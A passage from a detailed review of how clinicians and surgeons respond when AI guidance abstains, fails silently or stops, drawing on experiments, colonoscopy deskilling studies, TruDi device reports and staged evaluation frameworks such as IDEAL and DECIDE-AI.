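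The researchers chose which predictions to hide by comparing them with the known diagnoses. They picked 28 of the 135, on which the model's average accuracy was 10%. The table covers only these 28 conditions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A missed treatment means the patient had the condition and the clinician did not treat it, and an unneeded treatment means the clinician treated a condition the patient did not have.

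| Measure | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
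| False diagnoses | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |

(The first version of the paper, from August 2025, gave accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, which fits automation bias. Withholding them recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. But with the predictions withheld, clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant relative increase of 35%. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that was not significant. A simulation based on the no-AI answers would have predicted 31 missed treatments per 100 needed, 11 fewer than actually occurred.

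Withholding the predictions was still no worse than showing them. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments either way, and withholding prevented many unneeded ones. When patients had the condition, clinicians left it untreated about as often after reading "the model defers to you" as after seeing a low score that wrongly indicated the condition was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness.

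### How far to trust the result

The cases without AI always came first, which is a weakness. Clinicians in both groups missed more treatments in the later cases, and tiredness could have contributed. However, where the AI's predictions were mostly right, the rate of missed treatments was 13% in one group and 11% in the other, compared with 15% without AI. This is evidence against tiredness, but it is not conclusive, because the correct predictions could have offset its effect. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether tiredness contributed.

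The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. However, the reported significance tests compare each group with the no-AI cases, not with the other group. The results also depend on only 28 conditions in 23 patients, which helps explain the wide intervals.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so that they could separate the effect of abstaining from how well the system chooses when to abstain. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and let some wrong ones through. The experiment is therefore a good test of how clinicians respond to the message, but a poor guide to how much a real system would help.

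The setting was also unlike an operating room. The clinicians could reread the case, had no bleeding patient to manage, and couldn't harm anyone by making a mistake. The survey took a median of about 20 minutes, so the result can't reflect any loss of skill from long use of AI.

Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the effect. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the system withheld predictions. Among the 78 who had, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was significant.

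### Why would clinicians miss more?

Clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, they should have become less willing to diagnose the condition in anyone, leading to more misses and fewer false alarms. The diagnoses fit this well, as missed diagnoses rose by 7 points, false diagnoses fell by 7, and accuracy hardly changed. The treatments fit less well, because missed treatments rose by 11 points while unneeded ones stayed about the same. The intervals are so wide that neither pattern is firm evidence.

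The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn the clinicians' attention. If the AI gives pneumonia a high score and withholds its prediction for heart failure, a clinician may settle on pneumonia and stop looking. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. Both explanations predict more misses, so the overall rates can't distinguish them. Comparing patients for whom the AI did and did not display another likely cause would help. If attention is the reason, the extra misses should occur mainly when another likely cause was displayed.

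Some clinicians may have misunderstood the message. All the clinicians selected the right statement in the check at the start, but they may have forgotten it several cases later. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the system abstained (an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but it isn't clear why a harder case would lead to less treatment rather than more.

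### When a deferral message helped

An earlier experiment found that telling people that the AI had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 volunteers whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI would defer on all 80 photographs, which the researchers chose so that its prediction was right for half. Each volunteer saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions.

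| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

(The figures on the right are calculated from averages in the paper.)

When the prediction was hidden, telling volunteers that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that volunteers took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult, and concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, mostly because of the photographs the AI got wrong. When volunteers saw a wrong prediction and weren't told about the deferral, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The volunteers tended to struggle with the same photographs as the AI, so they were least sure of themselves when its prediction was wrong.

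The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Bondi and colleagues compared showing a message with showing none in a task where everyone knew an AI was involved, while Jabbour and colleagues compared showing a message with having no AI. Participants in the wildlife study also answered only one question about each photograph, so no other predictions could distract them. The wildlife results are for overall accuracy, which can rise even if people overlook more animals. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other images, uses or levels of expertise.

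### Later experiments

A search found no direct replication of either experiment. Two studies from 2026 do suggest that abstention can affect people's decisions in other ways.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that systems trained on unbalanced data tend to defer the rarer kind of case. They then asked 226 volunteers to classify 150 images of galaxies that an AI had deferred. Volunteers classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, compared with 72% when half were. They may have expected a more even mix, and after a long run of identical answers they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. This effect can't explain the clinicians' missed treatments, since each clinician saw only about four deferrals. But it could matter for an overlay that abstains mainly when an artery is in an unusual place, because a surgeon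 who met several such arteries in a row might begin to doubt a correct judgement.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's abstention affects whether people accept its later advice. They had 455 volunteers make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 volunteers who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% of those who had experienced abstention accepted this later advice, compared with 38% of those who had always received advice. Among the other volunteers, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

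The confident volunteers also reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes abstained. Having to weigh its advice against their own opinion every time may have tired them. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it did no harm. On a new procedure, even the outlines an overlay does show may be wrong, and a surgeon who has become more willing to follow them could do worse.

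### What this could mean for a hidden bile duct

I found no study that withheld an overlay from surgeons and measured what they did next, so the following is inference. Gallbladder removal is a useful example because its most serious errors are usually errors of recognition. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which were caused mainly by visual misperception. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, for the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to it. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, but cutting the common bile duct can cause lasting harm.

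Markings on the screen can influence these judgements. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* reports that an AI display changed viewers' judgement in 27% of cases, and that 70% of the changes were safer. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes an overlay that marks an "alert zone" around the tissue where an injury is most likely. If a mark can change where a surgeon is willing to cut, the lack of one may also do so.

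Suppose an overlay normally outlines both ducts. When inflammation hides part of the anatomy, the overlay withholds the outline of the common bile duct but still labels another tube "cystic duct". The surgeon might assume the common bile duct is somewhere else because it isn't outlined, and take the label as confirmation that the tube is safe to cut. Missing a condition in the hospital experiment meant doing nothing about it, but failing to recognize the common bile duct could lead the surgeon to cut it.

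The effect may be weaker in surgery. A patient may or may not have pneumonia, but surgeons know there is a common bile duct to find. They are also trained to establish the critical view of safety before clipping anything. The message might even make them look harder, as it seems to have done with the wildlife photographs. But a surgeon during an operation has less time to think than a clinician filling in a survey, and can't undo a cut.

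The size of the effect can't be carried over to surgeons either. Among the hospital clinicians, missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points, which was a relative increase of 35%. If surgeons working alone misidentified the duct in 20 of 1,000 difficult views, the same relative increase would add 7 errors, while the same percentage-point increase would add 110.

Surgeons identify the cystic duct partly by ruling out the common bile duct, so an overlay that can't locate the common bile duct should probably withhold the "cystic duct" label as well.

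### Choosing the words

No experiment compared the four messages in the table. The second column is a judgement about how a surgeon might read each one.

| Display | Possible reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No output | "There is nothing here to avoid" | Hides the abstention |
| "Uncertain" | "It found nothing definite" | Gives no reason and no instruction |
| "Outside my training" | "I can't rely on this system here" | False if the real problem is blood or smoke |
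| "Uncertain, check by another method" | "I need to confirm this myself" | Takes time, and loses force if it appears often |

Silence is probably the worst choice for an overlay that normally marks the duct. The wildlife experiment offers some support, since volunteers did better when they knew about the deferral. But a misleading message can be worse than silence. In Patterson and Kunar (2024), *The message matters*, 152 volunteers looked for cancers in mammograms with help from an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. Some saw a message only when the AI suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", and missed more cancers. No volunteers worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether silence was neutral. It does suggest that an abstention message should not sound like an all-clear.

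"Uncertain" is the closest of the four to "the model defers to you", and it may have the same drawback. The surgeon can't tell from it whether the doubt is about where the duct is or about whether the duct is in view at all.

The message "Outside my training" is harder to mistake for a finding about the patient. It also gives the surgeon reason to distrust the other outlines, which is right when the whole procedure is new. But the message has to be true, and when unfamiliar operations are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false. Checking the booking records might be a better way to trigger the message.

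Only the last message tells the surgeon what to do. For a bile duct, Cosma and colleagues list imaging during the operation, advice from an experienced colleague, and bailout surgery, which means switching to a safer operation such as removing only part of the gallbladder. The hospital clinicians had also been told to make their own assessment, but they had to confirm that instruction only once, before the AI cases began. Repeating it beside each withheld answer might work better.

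A message for this situation could read: "Common bile duct not outlined. It may be in view. Confirm its position before clipping." The second sentence is meant to keep the surgeon from assuming that the duct is elsewhere because it isn't outlined. If the system can identify the reason, such as blood or an untested approach, the message should include it. Cosma and colleagues warn against "green-light" language that implies permission to cut, so when the outline returns, the display should show it without announcing that the area is safe.

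## What happens when guidance fails silently or stops abruptly?

A message beside a hidden outline helps only if the system has detected a problem and the surgeon has time to read it. A search found no study that compared kinds of overlay failure during operations, so the evidence below comes from injury reports, hospital records, simulations and colonoscopy.

### One moment near an artery

Suppose a surgeon is cutting through fat near a hidden artery. The overlay has outlined the artery correctly for 20 minutes, and the surgeon has stayed 10 mm to the left of the outline. The table shows four things that could happen next.

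| Case | What the surgeon sees | What the surgeon may believe | What the surgeon can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | A sharp outline marked 95%, now 8 mm to the right of the artery | The outline still shows where the artery is | Stop and check, though nothing on the screen gives a reason to |
| Silent disengagement | The usual camera picture with no outline | The artery is no longer in view | Notice the change and check, if it happens in time |
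| Abrupt disengagement with notice | No outline, and the words "Guidance stopped" | The artery is probably still near its last marked position | Hold still and locate the artery another way |
| Prepared handover | The outline, with a warning that guidance will soon stop | There is time for one more check | Finish or undo the current step, confirm the artery's position, then turn the outline off |

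In the silent failure, a surgeon who keeps 10 mm from the outline will be cutting 2 mm from the artery. A software freeze can have the same effect if the last outline stays on the screen while the camera moves, because the outline no longer follows the artery.

When guidance disengages silently, the image on the screen at least changes. But a surgeon who is watching the scissors may miss the change, and one who is used to a flickering overlay may ignore it. With a notice, the surgeon knows the overlay has stopped but still has to work out where the artery is. The surgeon can usually hold still long enough to do that, unless the patient is bleeding or a clip is half closed.

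In a prepared handover, the system warns the surgeon while the outline is still reliable, so the surgeon can compare it with the tissue before it disappears. If the system detects that the outline may already be wrong, it should hide the outline at once and alert the surgeon, because showing it for another 30 seconds would prolong a silent failure. Failures before the first incision, such as the start-up failures in the live pituitary study, are easier to handle because the surgeon has not yet begun to rely on the overlay.

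### Why a missing outline can look like a missing artery

While an overlay is working, it is reasonable to take a missing outline as a sign that there is no artery. Suppose the overlay outlines the artery in 95% of the views that contain it and never draws an outline in the others. The surgeon moves the camera to a place where the artery has a 50% chance of being in view. If no outline appears, that chance falls to

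(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.8%.

If the overlay has silently stopped, though, no outline would appear whether or not the artery was there, so the chance that it is there is still 50%. A surgeon who doesn't know that the overlay has stopped would underestimate this chance about tenfold. The error would be larger with a better overlay, because if it normally found the artery in 99% of views, the surgeon would estimate the chance at 1%.

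Habit may add to the problem. In a letter published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the bowel wall when AI was marking polyps. They describe these doctors as "basically looking for AI markings and not for polyps". A surgeon who has started to look for the AI's outline instead of the artery might stop searching when no outline appears. If the guidance fails silently, the surgeon also gets no notice that it is missing, unlike the clinicians who missed more treatments after reading "the model defers to you".

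A small "guidance running" sign would help, but only if it depends on the model's output. If it stayed on whenever the program was open, it would make a silent stop harder to notice.

### The TruDi reports

The TruDi navigation system, used in sinus surgery, may have had something like a silent failure. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added machine learning in 2021. By then, the FDA had received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

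According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

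The figures average about 2.7 reports a year before the change and 25 a year afterwards. But the investigation doesn't give the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. The reports are also unconfirmed, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, argues that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury.

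Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, who was a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed their balloon procedures to widen a sinus opening in June 2022 and May 2023. In the first case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, it fits a silent failure. Reuters could not see the records because a court order protects them. The second patient alleges that Acclarent set an accuracy goal of only 80% for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it.

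Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and a search found no later ruling. *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that month that a federal judge in Fort Worth had asked both sides in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve an evidence dispute between themselves. The court and the description match the second patient's case. Details of the AI have been hard to obtain. Manatt's *AI Litigation Update* describes a patient who, before suing, sought testimony from Acclarent on matters including the name of the AI's supplier. A trial court granted the request in April 2024, but an appeals court cancelled what appears to be the same order that June, according to *Texas Court* (Law360, 2024).

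None of this evidence shows that out-of-distribution input caused an injury. The AI functions that Acclarent advertised identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points, while a magnetic sensor tracks the instrument. An incorrect instrument position could therefore come from the tracking, from poor alignment with the scan or from a fault in ordinary software.

An ordinary software error affected TruDi in 2023. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units. When surgeons used a particular curette, a scraping instrument, with one version of the software, the system displayed its tip in the wrong position. The FDA lists the cause as a software design change and does not mention AI. Acclarent asked hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed an update. The recall doesn't explain the two strokes, since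 the lawsuits describe balloon procedures, but it shows that guidance can fail silently even when the patient and scan are routine. A detector for unfamiliar images would not have caught this error, but a surgeon might have noticed it by touching a known landmark with the curette.

### Working without AI after relying on it

When guidance stops, the surgeon relies more on their own skill, which long use of AI could have weakened. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video and doctors can easily work with or without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least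 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no randomised comparison between the two periods, so something else may have changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A changed habit could be as dangerous as a lost skill for a surgeon whose overlay has just vanished.

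Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how many adenomas they find. The patients also differed between the two periods, but the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it, because the doctors were more likely to find adenomas in men. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The missed adenomas may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, though advanced adenomas were too rare to settle this.

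*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of skill over three years at a single centre. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the study kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

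The matching may also have been imperfect. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group confirms that doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients without AI and 16 with it. The group argues that the AI is unlikely to have caused the gap, because these cancers were large and easy to see. It attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients, which could also have affected the main comparison.

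Doctors in both studies continued to use AI for some patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the question more directly by removing the AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means that doctors found fewer growths afterwards.

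| Doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients while the AI was on and in 36.3% afterwards. Their apparent lasting gain over the period before the AI almost disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the interval rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall to about 23%.

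The evidence therefore leans against a large loss of skill but doesn't rule out a smaller one. All of these doctors knew before they started that they would be working without AI, so the studies measured their unaided skill but not the effect of losing AI unexpectedly partway through a procedure.

### How long does it take to take over?

Surgical robots provide some evidence on sudden stops, because a faulty robot can force the team to finish the operation another way. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) summarised studies from individual hospitals. On average, robots malfunctioned in 3% of operations, and malfunctions led the team to switch to another surgical method in 0.9% of all operations.

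In their own analysis of reports to the FDA, Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 events in about 1.75 million robotic operations between 2000 and 2013, or 0.6%, a fifth of the malfunction rate in the hospital studies. The hospitals may have counted minor faults, including some found before surgery, but Alemzadeh and colleagues also warn that many events go unreported. Counts like those for TruDi can therefore be too low, and they can also mislead about the cause.

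Newer robots can fail more often. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci*, a review of urological surgery, cites one study that found technical failure rates of 14% for the newer Hugo robot and 0.5% for the established da Vinci. Another study recorded 20 malfunctions with Hugo and four with da Vinci, and half took more than five minutes to resolve. The studies reported no harm to patients from these faults, and the manufacturer has since fixed many of them with a software update.

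A safety feature can cause an abrupt stop. *Portable endovascular disposable robotic assistant (PEDRA) for image-guided peripheral endovascular interventions* reports the first 20 uses of a robot that steers wires through blood vessels. In five of the first ten, an oversensitive fail-safe reacted to friction and put the robot into an error mode, and the doctors finished by hand. Updated units had no such stops in the next ten. An overlay could have the same problem during its first operations with a new approach, when its developers have had little chance to adjust the threshold for stopping.

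Most timings come from simulations. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams practised responding to a cardiac arrest while a robot was attached to the patient. They took an average of 58 seconds to begin chest compressions in the first round and 32 seconds in the third. Detaching the robot took 21 seconds with one model and 41 with another. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulated emergency conversions from robotic to open prostate surgery. The time to convert fell by 55% over the 20 simulations. Slower conversions tended to involve more errors, and 70% of the errors came from doing tasks in the wrong order.

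A surgeon who loses an overlay has less to do physically than one whose robot fails, because the instruments still work and nobody has to detach a robot. But finding an artery again may take longer than detaching a robot. A failed robot is also obvious to everyone in the room, so these timings are relevant to an announced stop but not to how long a silent failure would last.

In studies of automated driving, the time people take to resume control varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when they felt ready, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. Recovery also involves more than taking hold of the controls. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Their attention to the road was more stable when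 the automation switched off at regular, predictable times than when it switched off because they had looked away.

The number of seconds from driving can't be applied to surgery, because a car keeps moving during the handover, while a surgeon can usually hold still. The driver may also have stopped steering, whereas a surgeon using an overlay has been operating throughout. The finding that predictable handovers went better is more useful, and it supports stopping guidance between steps of an operation rather than partway through a step.

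### Sharing control by degrees

A handover can be gradual. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental surgical robot, can share control with a human operator. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this, in which the task was to cut along a marked pattern on pig fat with an electric cutting tool while blood hid part of the pattern. The researchers first measured how accurately the robot and the human each followed the pattern, then used the results to decide how much control each should have.

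A weighted average shows how such a system can work:

movement = *w* × (robot's command) + (1 − *w*) × (human's command).

The weight *w* is close to 1 when the robot detects the pattern clearly and falls as its confidence drops. If the robot's command is 2 mm to the left, the human's is 1 mm to the right and *w* is 0.75, the tool moves 1.25 mm to the left. As *w* falls towards zero, the human gradually takes over.

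In the experiment, shared control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% over manual control and reduced the operator's working time to 44% of the manual time. But blood on a marked pattern is a visible and familiar problem. In an unfamiliar operation, misplaced confidence would keep *w* high and leave the robot mostly in control. Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one, as in the earlier example of a robot steering around an obstacle.

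The group later tried a simpler division of work. In *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure* (2021), Kam, Saeidi and colleagues had STAR place stitches in artificial tissue by itself when its confidence was high and otherwise prompt the operator to adjust the position. It placed 85.4% of stitches accurately on its own and 98.1% with human help on about a quarter of them. The robot prompted the operator before placing the stitch, so the operator took over at a natural pause. In 2022, STAR joined sections of intestine in live pigs, with an operator choosing among plans the robot generated.

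An overlay has no movement to share, but it could fade its outline as confidence falls. However, the surgeon might take a faint outline to mean that the artery's position is uncertain, that the artery may not be there, or that it lies deeper in the tissue. Asking for a check before the next step, as the later version of STAR does, seems better than fading.

### Designing a fallback

No study has tested a complete fallback for a surgical overlay, but the evidence above suggests that it would need to warn the surgeon as early as possible. Suppose the surgeon takes 5 seconds to notice and read a warning, 15 to finish a cut or release the tissue, and 40 to find the artery with a Doppler probe. A prepared handover then needs 60 seconds' notice. Smoke that builds up gradually might allow that much, but a software crash allows none. For an untested approach, the overlay can stay off from the start.

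Because some failures come without warning, the surgeon needs another source of guidance before entering the dangerous area. If the probe is ready and the surgeon has just used it to confirm the artery's position, the handover in this example takes 20 seconds instead of 60. The other source should not be prone to the same mistakes as the overlay. A second model trained on similar videos might be. The surgeon can check a navigation system by touching a landmark whose position is certain.

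A program that has crashed can't display a warning that it has stopped. A separate program should therefore check that new outlines keep arriving for the current video and, if they don't, clear the old outline and display a notice. The notice would alert the surgical team to a freeze or a silent disengagement. This check would not detect an overlay that keeps outlining the wrong vessel, which is another reason for independent checks at fixed points.

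The notice should show whether guidance is likely to return, as well as why it stopped. Surgical robots already make a similar distinction. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* describes a yellow light for faults that staff can clear by following on-screen instructions, and a red light for those that require at least a restart. An overlay could add "clear the view to continue" or "guidance off for this operation" to the reason. If the system can't identify the reason, the notice should show that it is unknown.

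Developers and surgeons should agree on safe stopping points before the first operation. Near an artery, these might be before opening the tissue around it, after exposing it, and before placing a clip. At each point, the surgeon would confirm the anatomy without the overlay and then decide whether to continue using it. If the overlay predicts trouble between two points, the surgeon can return to the last safe position. If the outline is already suspect, the system should remove it immediately, at any stage of the operation.

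The team also needs to rehearse for the loss of guidance. Robotic surgery is decades old, yet *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports that there is still no widely adopted standard procedure for detaching a robot in an emergency. For an overlay, trainers could stop the guidance unexpectedly during a simulated operation and measure how long the surgeon takes to notice, stop cutting and find the artery. Some drills should leave a wrong outline on the screen, because a team that practises only announced stops will not learn to detect silent failures.

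Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how clinicians perform with and without it. These records would show whether unaided skill is falling before an emergency reveals it. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies already knew how to work without AI. Surgeons who use an overlay from their first case of a new procedure may never acquire that skill, so they should learn to find the artery without the overlay, in simulations or under supervision, before relying on it.

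## How can a system be tested before there are many cases?

A hospital can practise handling a simulated failure before its first case of a new procedure, without putting a patient at risk. Checking whether a displayed confidence of 95% is accurate requires real patients, and the first few provide only limited evidence. The IDEAL framework is surgery's standard sequence for testing new operations and devices, and the DECIDE-AI guideline covers how to report the first live tests of medical AI.

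### The IDEAL stages and DECIDE-AI

New drugs go through a fixed sequence of trials, while surgical innovation often happens haphazardly, according to *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*. IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), first published in 2009, gives surgery a similar sequence. The last column of the table uses invented results and counts each patient as one test of an overlay that displays 95%.

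| Stage | Who takes part | Purpose | What it could show about the 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No patients | Find faults in simulations and recordings | Calibration on past operations, which may not resemble the new one |
| 1 | Fewer than ten selected patients | Proof of concept | 6 of 6 outlines right: true accuracy between 54% and 100% |
| 2a | A few selected patients | Refine the system until it is stable | 27 of 30 right: between 73% and 98% |
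| 2b | Patients at several centres | Agree on whom to treat and how | 180 of 200 right: between 85% and 94%, so 95% is too high |
| 3 | Patients in a comparative trial, usually randomised | Compare with standard treatment | Whether showing the figure changes decisions or outcomes |
| 4 | Patients in a registry | Long-term monitoring | Rare errors, and calibration that worsens over time |

The number of patients is a poor guide to how mature an AI system is. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), which proposes a version of the IDEAL framework called IDEAL-AI, points out that a model may be trained on millions of stored observations and still have no evidence from live use. In IDEAL-AI, the stage also depends on the intended use, the range of hospitals and equipment, and the precision of the estimates. An overlay could therefore be at stage 4 for the standard operation but at stage 1 for a new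 approach to the same organ.

Researchers also apply the labels loosely. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* describes one study that assigned 37 patients to stage 1, and another that counted a simulation as stage 1 and its first three patients as stage 2a. The open register that IDEAL recommends would be especially useful for a rare operation. According to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, surgeons should record the first uses of a new procedure there, including failures. A second hospital could then learn of an overlay's early mistakes and avoid repeating them.

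DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the small live studies that come before a large trial. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts helped to agree on it, and that it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* Researchers have to state, for example, who should use the system and for which patients. Separate guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover the protocols and results of full trials. Because DECIDE-AI is about reporting, it sets no pass mark, and a study can follow it without measuring calibration.

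### The first live pituitary operations

The pituitary overlay study at University College London Hospitals followed both IDEAL and DECIDE-AI. A June 2026 preprint of its results, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, reports six patients, with the system running in four. The article that Khan and colleagues published in October adds two patients, for a total of eight enrolled and six in whom the system ran. Both versions report the same two failures, which happened on the same day, before surgery began, when the computer failed to start normally after a reboot and kept trying to start from a network. The team changed the start-up settings and the fault did not return.

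The surgeons used the system on its secondary monitor as a training and educational aid, alongside their usual navigation tools. The delay between the camera image and the overlay was 50 to 100 milliseconds, and surgeons noticed it in one operation. Reviewers of the recordings found no significant distraction of the surgeon, and no patient had a complication related to the AI. The four team members who used the system gave its feasibility a median rating of 4.8 out of 5. One of the four led all the operations and is also an author of the study.

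Six operations are enough to show that the system can run in a working operating theatre, and they exposed practical faults that would not have appeared in recordings. They are too few to show that it is safe, because six patients without a complication are compatible with a true complication rate of up to 46%.

They provide even less evidence about calibration. Khan and colleagues did not compare the displayed scores with how often the outlines were right. Such a comparison would have had little data for each version of the model, because the team kept improving it. The six operations used four versions, and no version was used in more than two patients. Two correct outlines out of two are compatible with a true accuracy of 16%. Stage 1 is meant for frequent changes, but they leave the team with hardly any data on the final version.

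The study also can't show how well the overlay would work in a new procedure. The AI was new, but the operation was established, and the team excluded patients who needed a non-standard approach. Two patients did have tumours that had come back after earlier treatment. In one, the outlines were only partially correct. In the other, the anatomy was distorted, but the centre of the sella outline was accurate.

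The next stage could provide more evidence. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2026) gives a target of about 20 to 30 patients, with the main results due in August 2028. The planned safety measures include the accuracy, volatility and latency of the output, but not calibration. The system already calculates a score for every frame, so measuring calibration would mostly require experts to judge which outlines were right.

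### The operation announced in August

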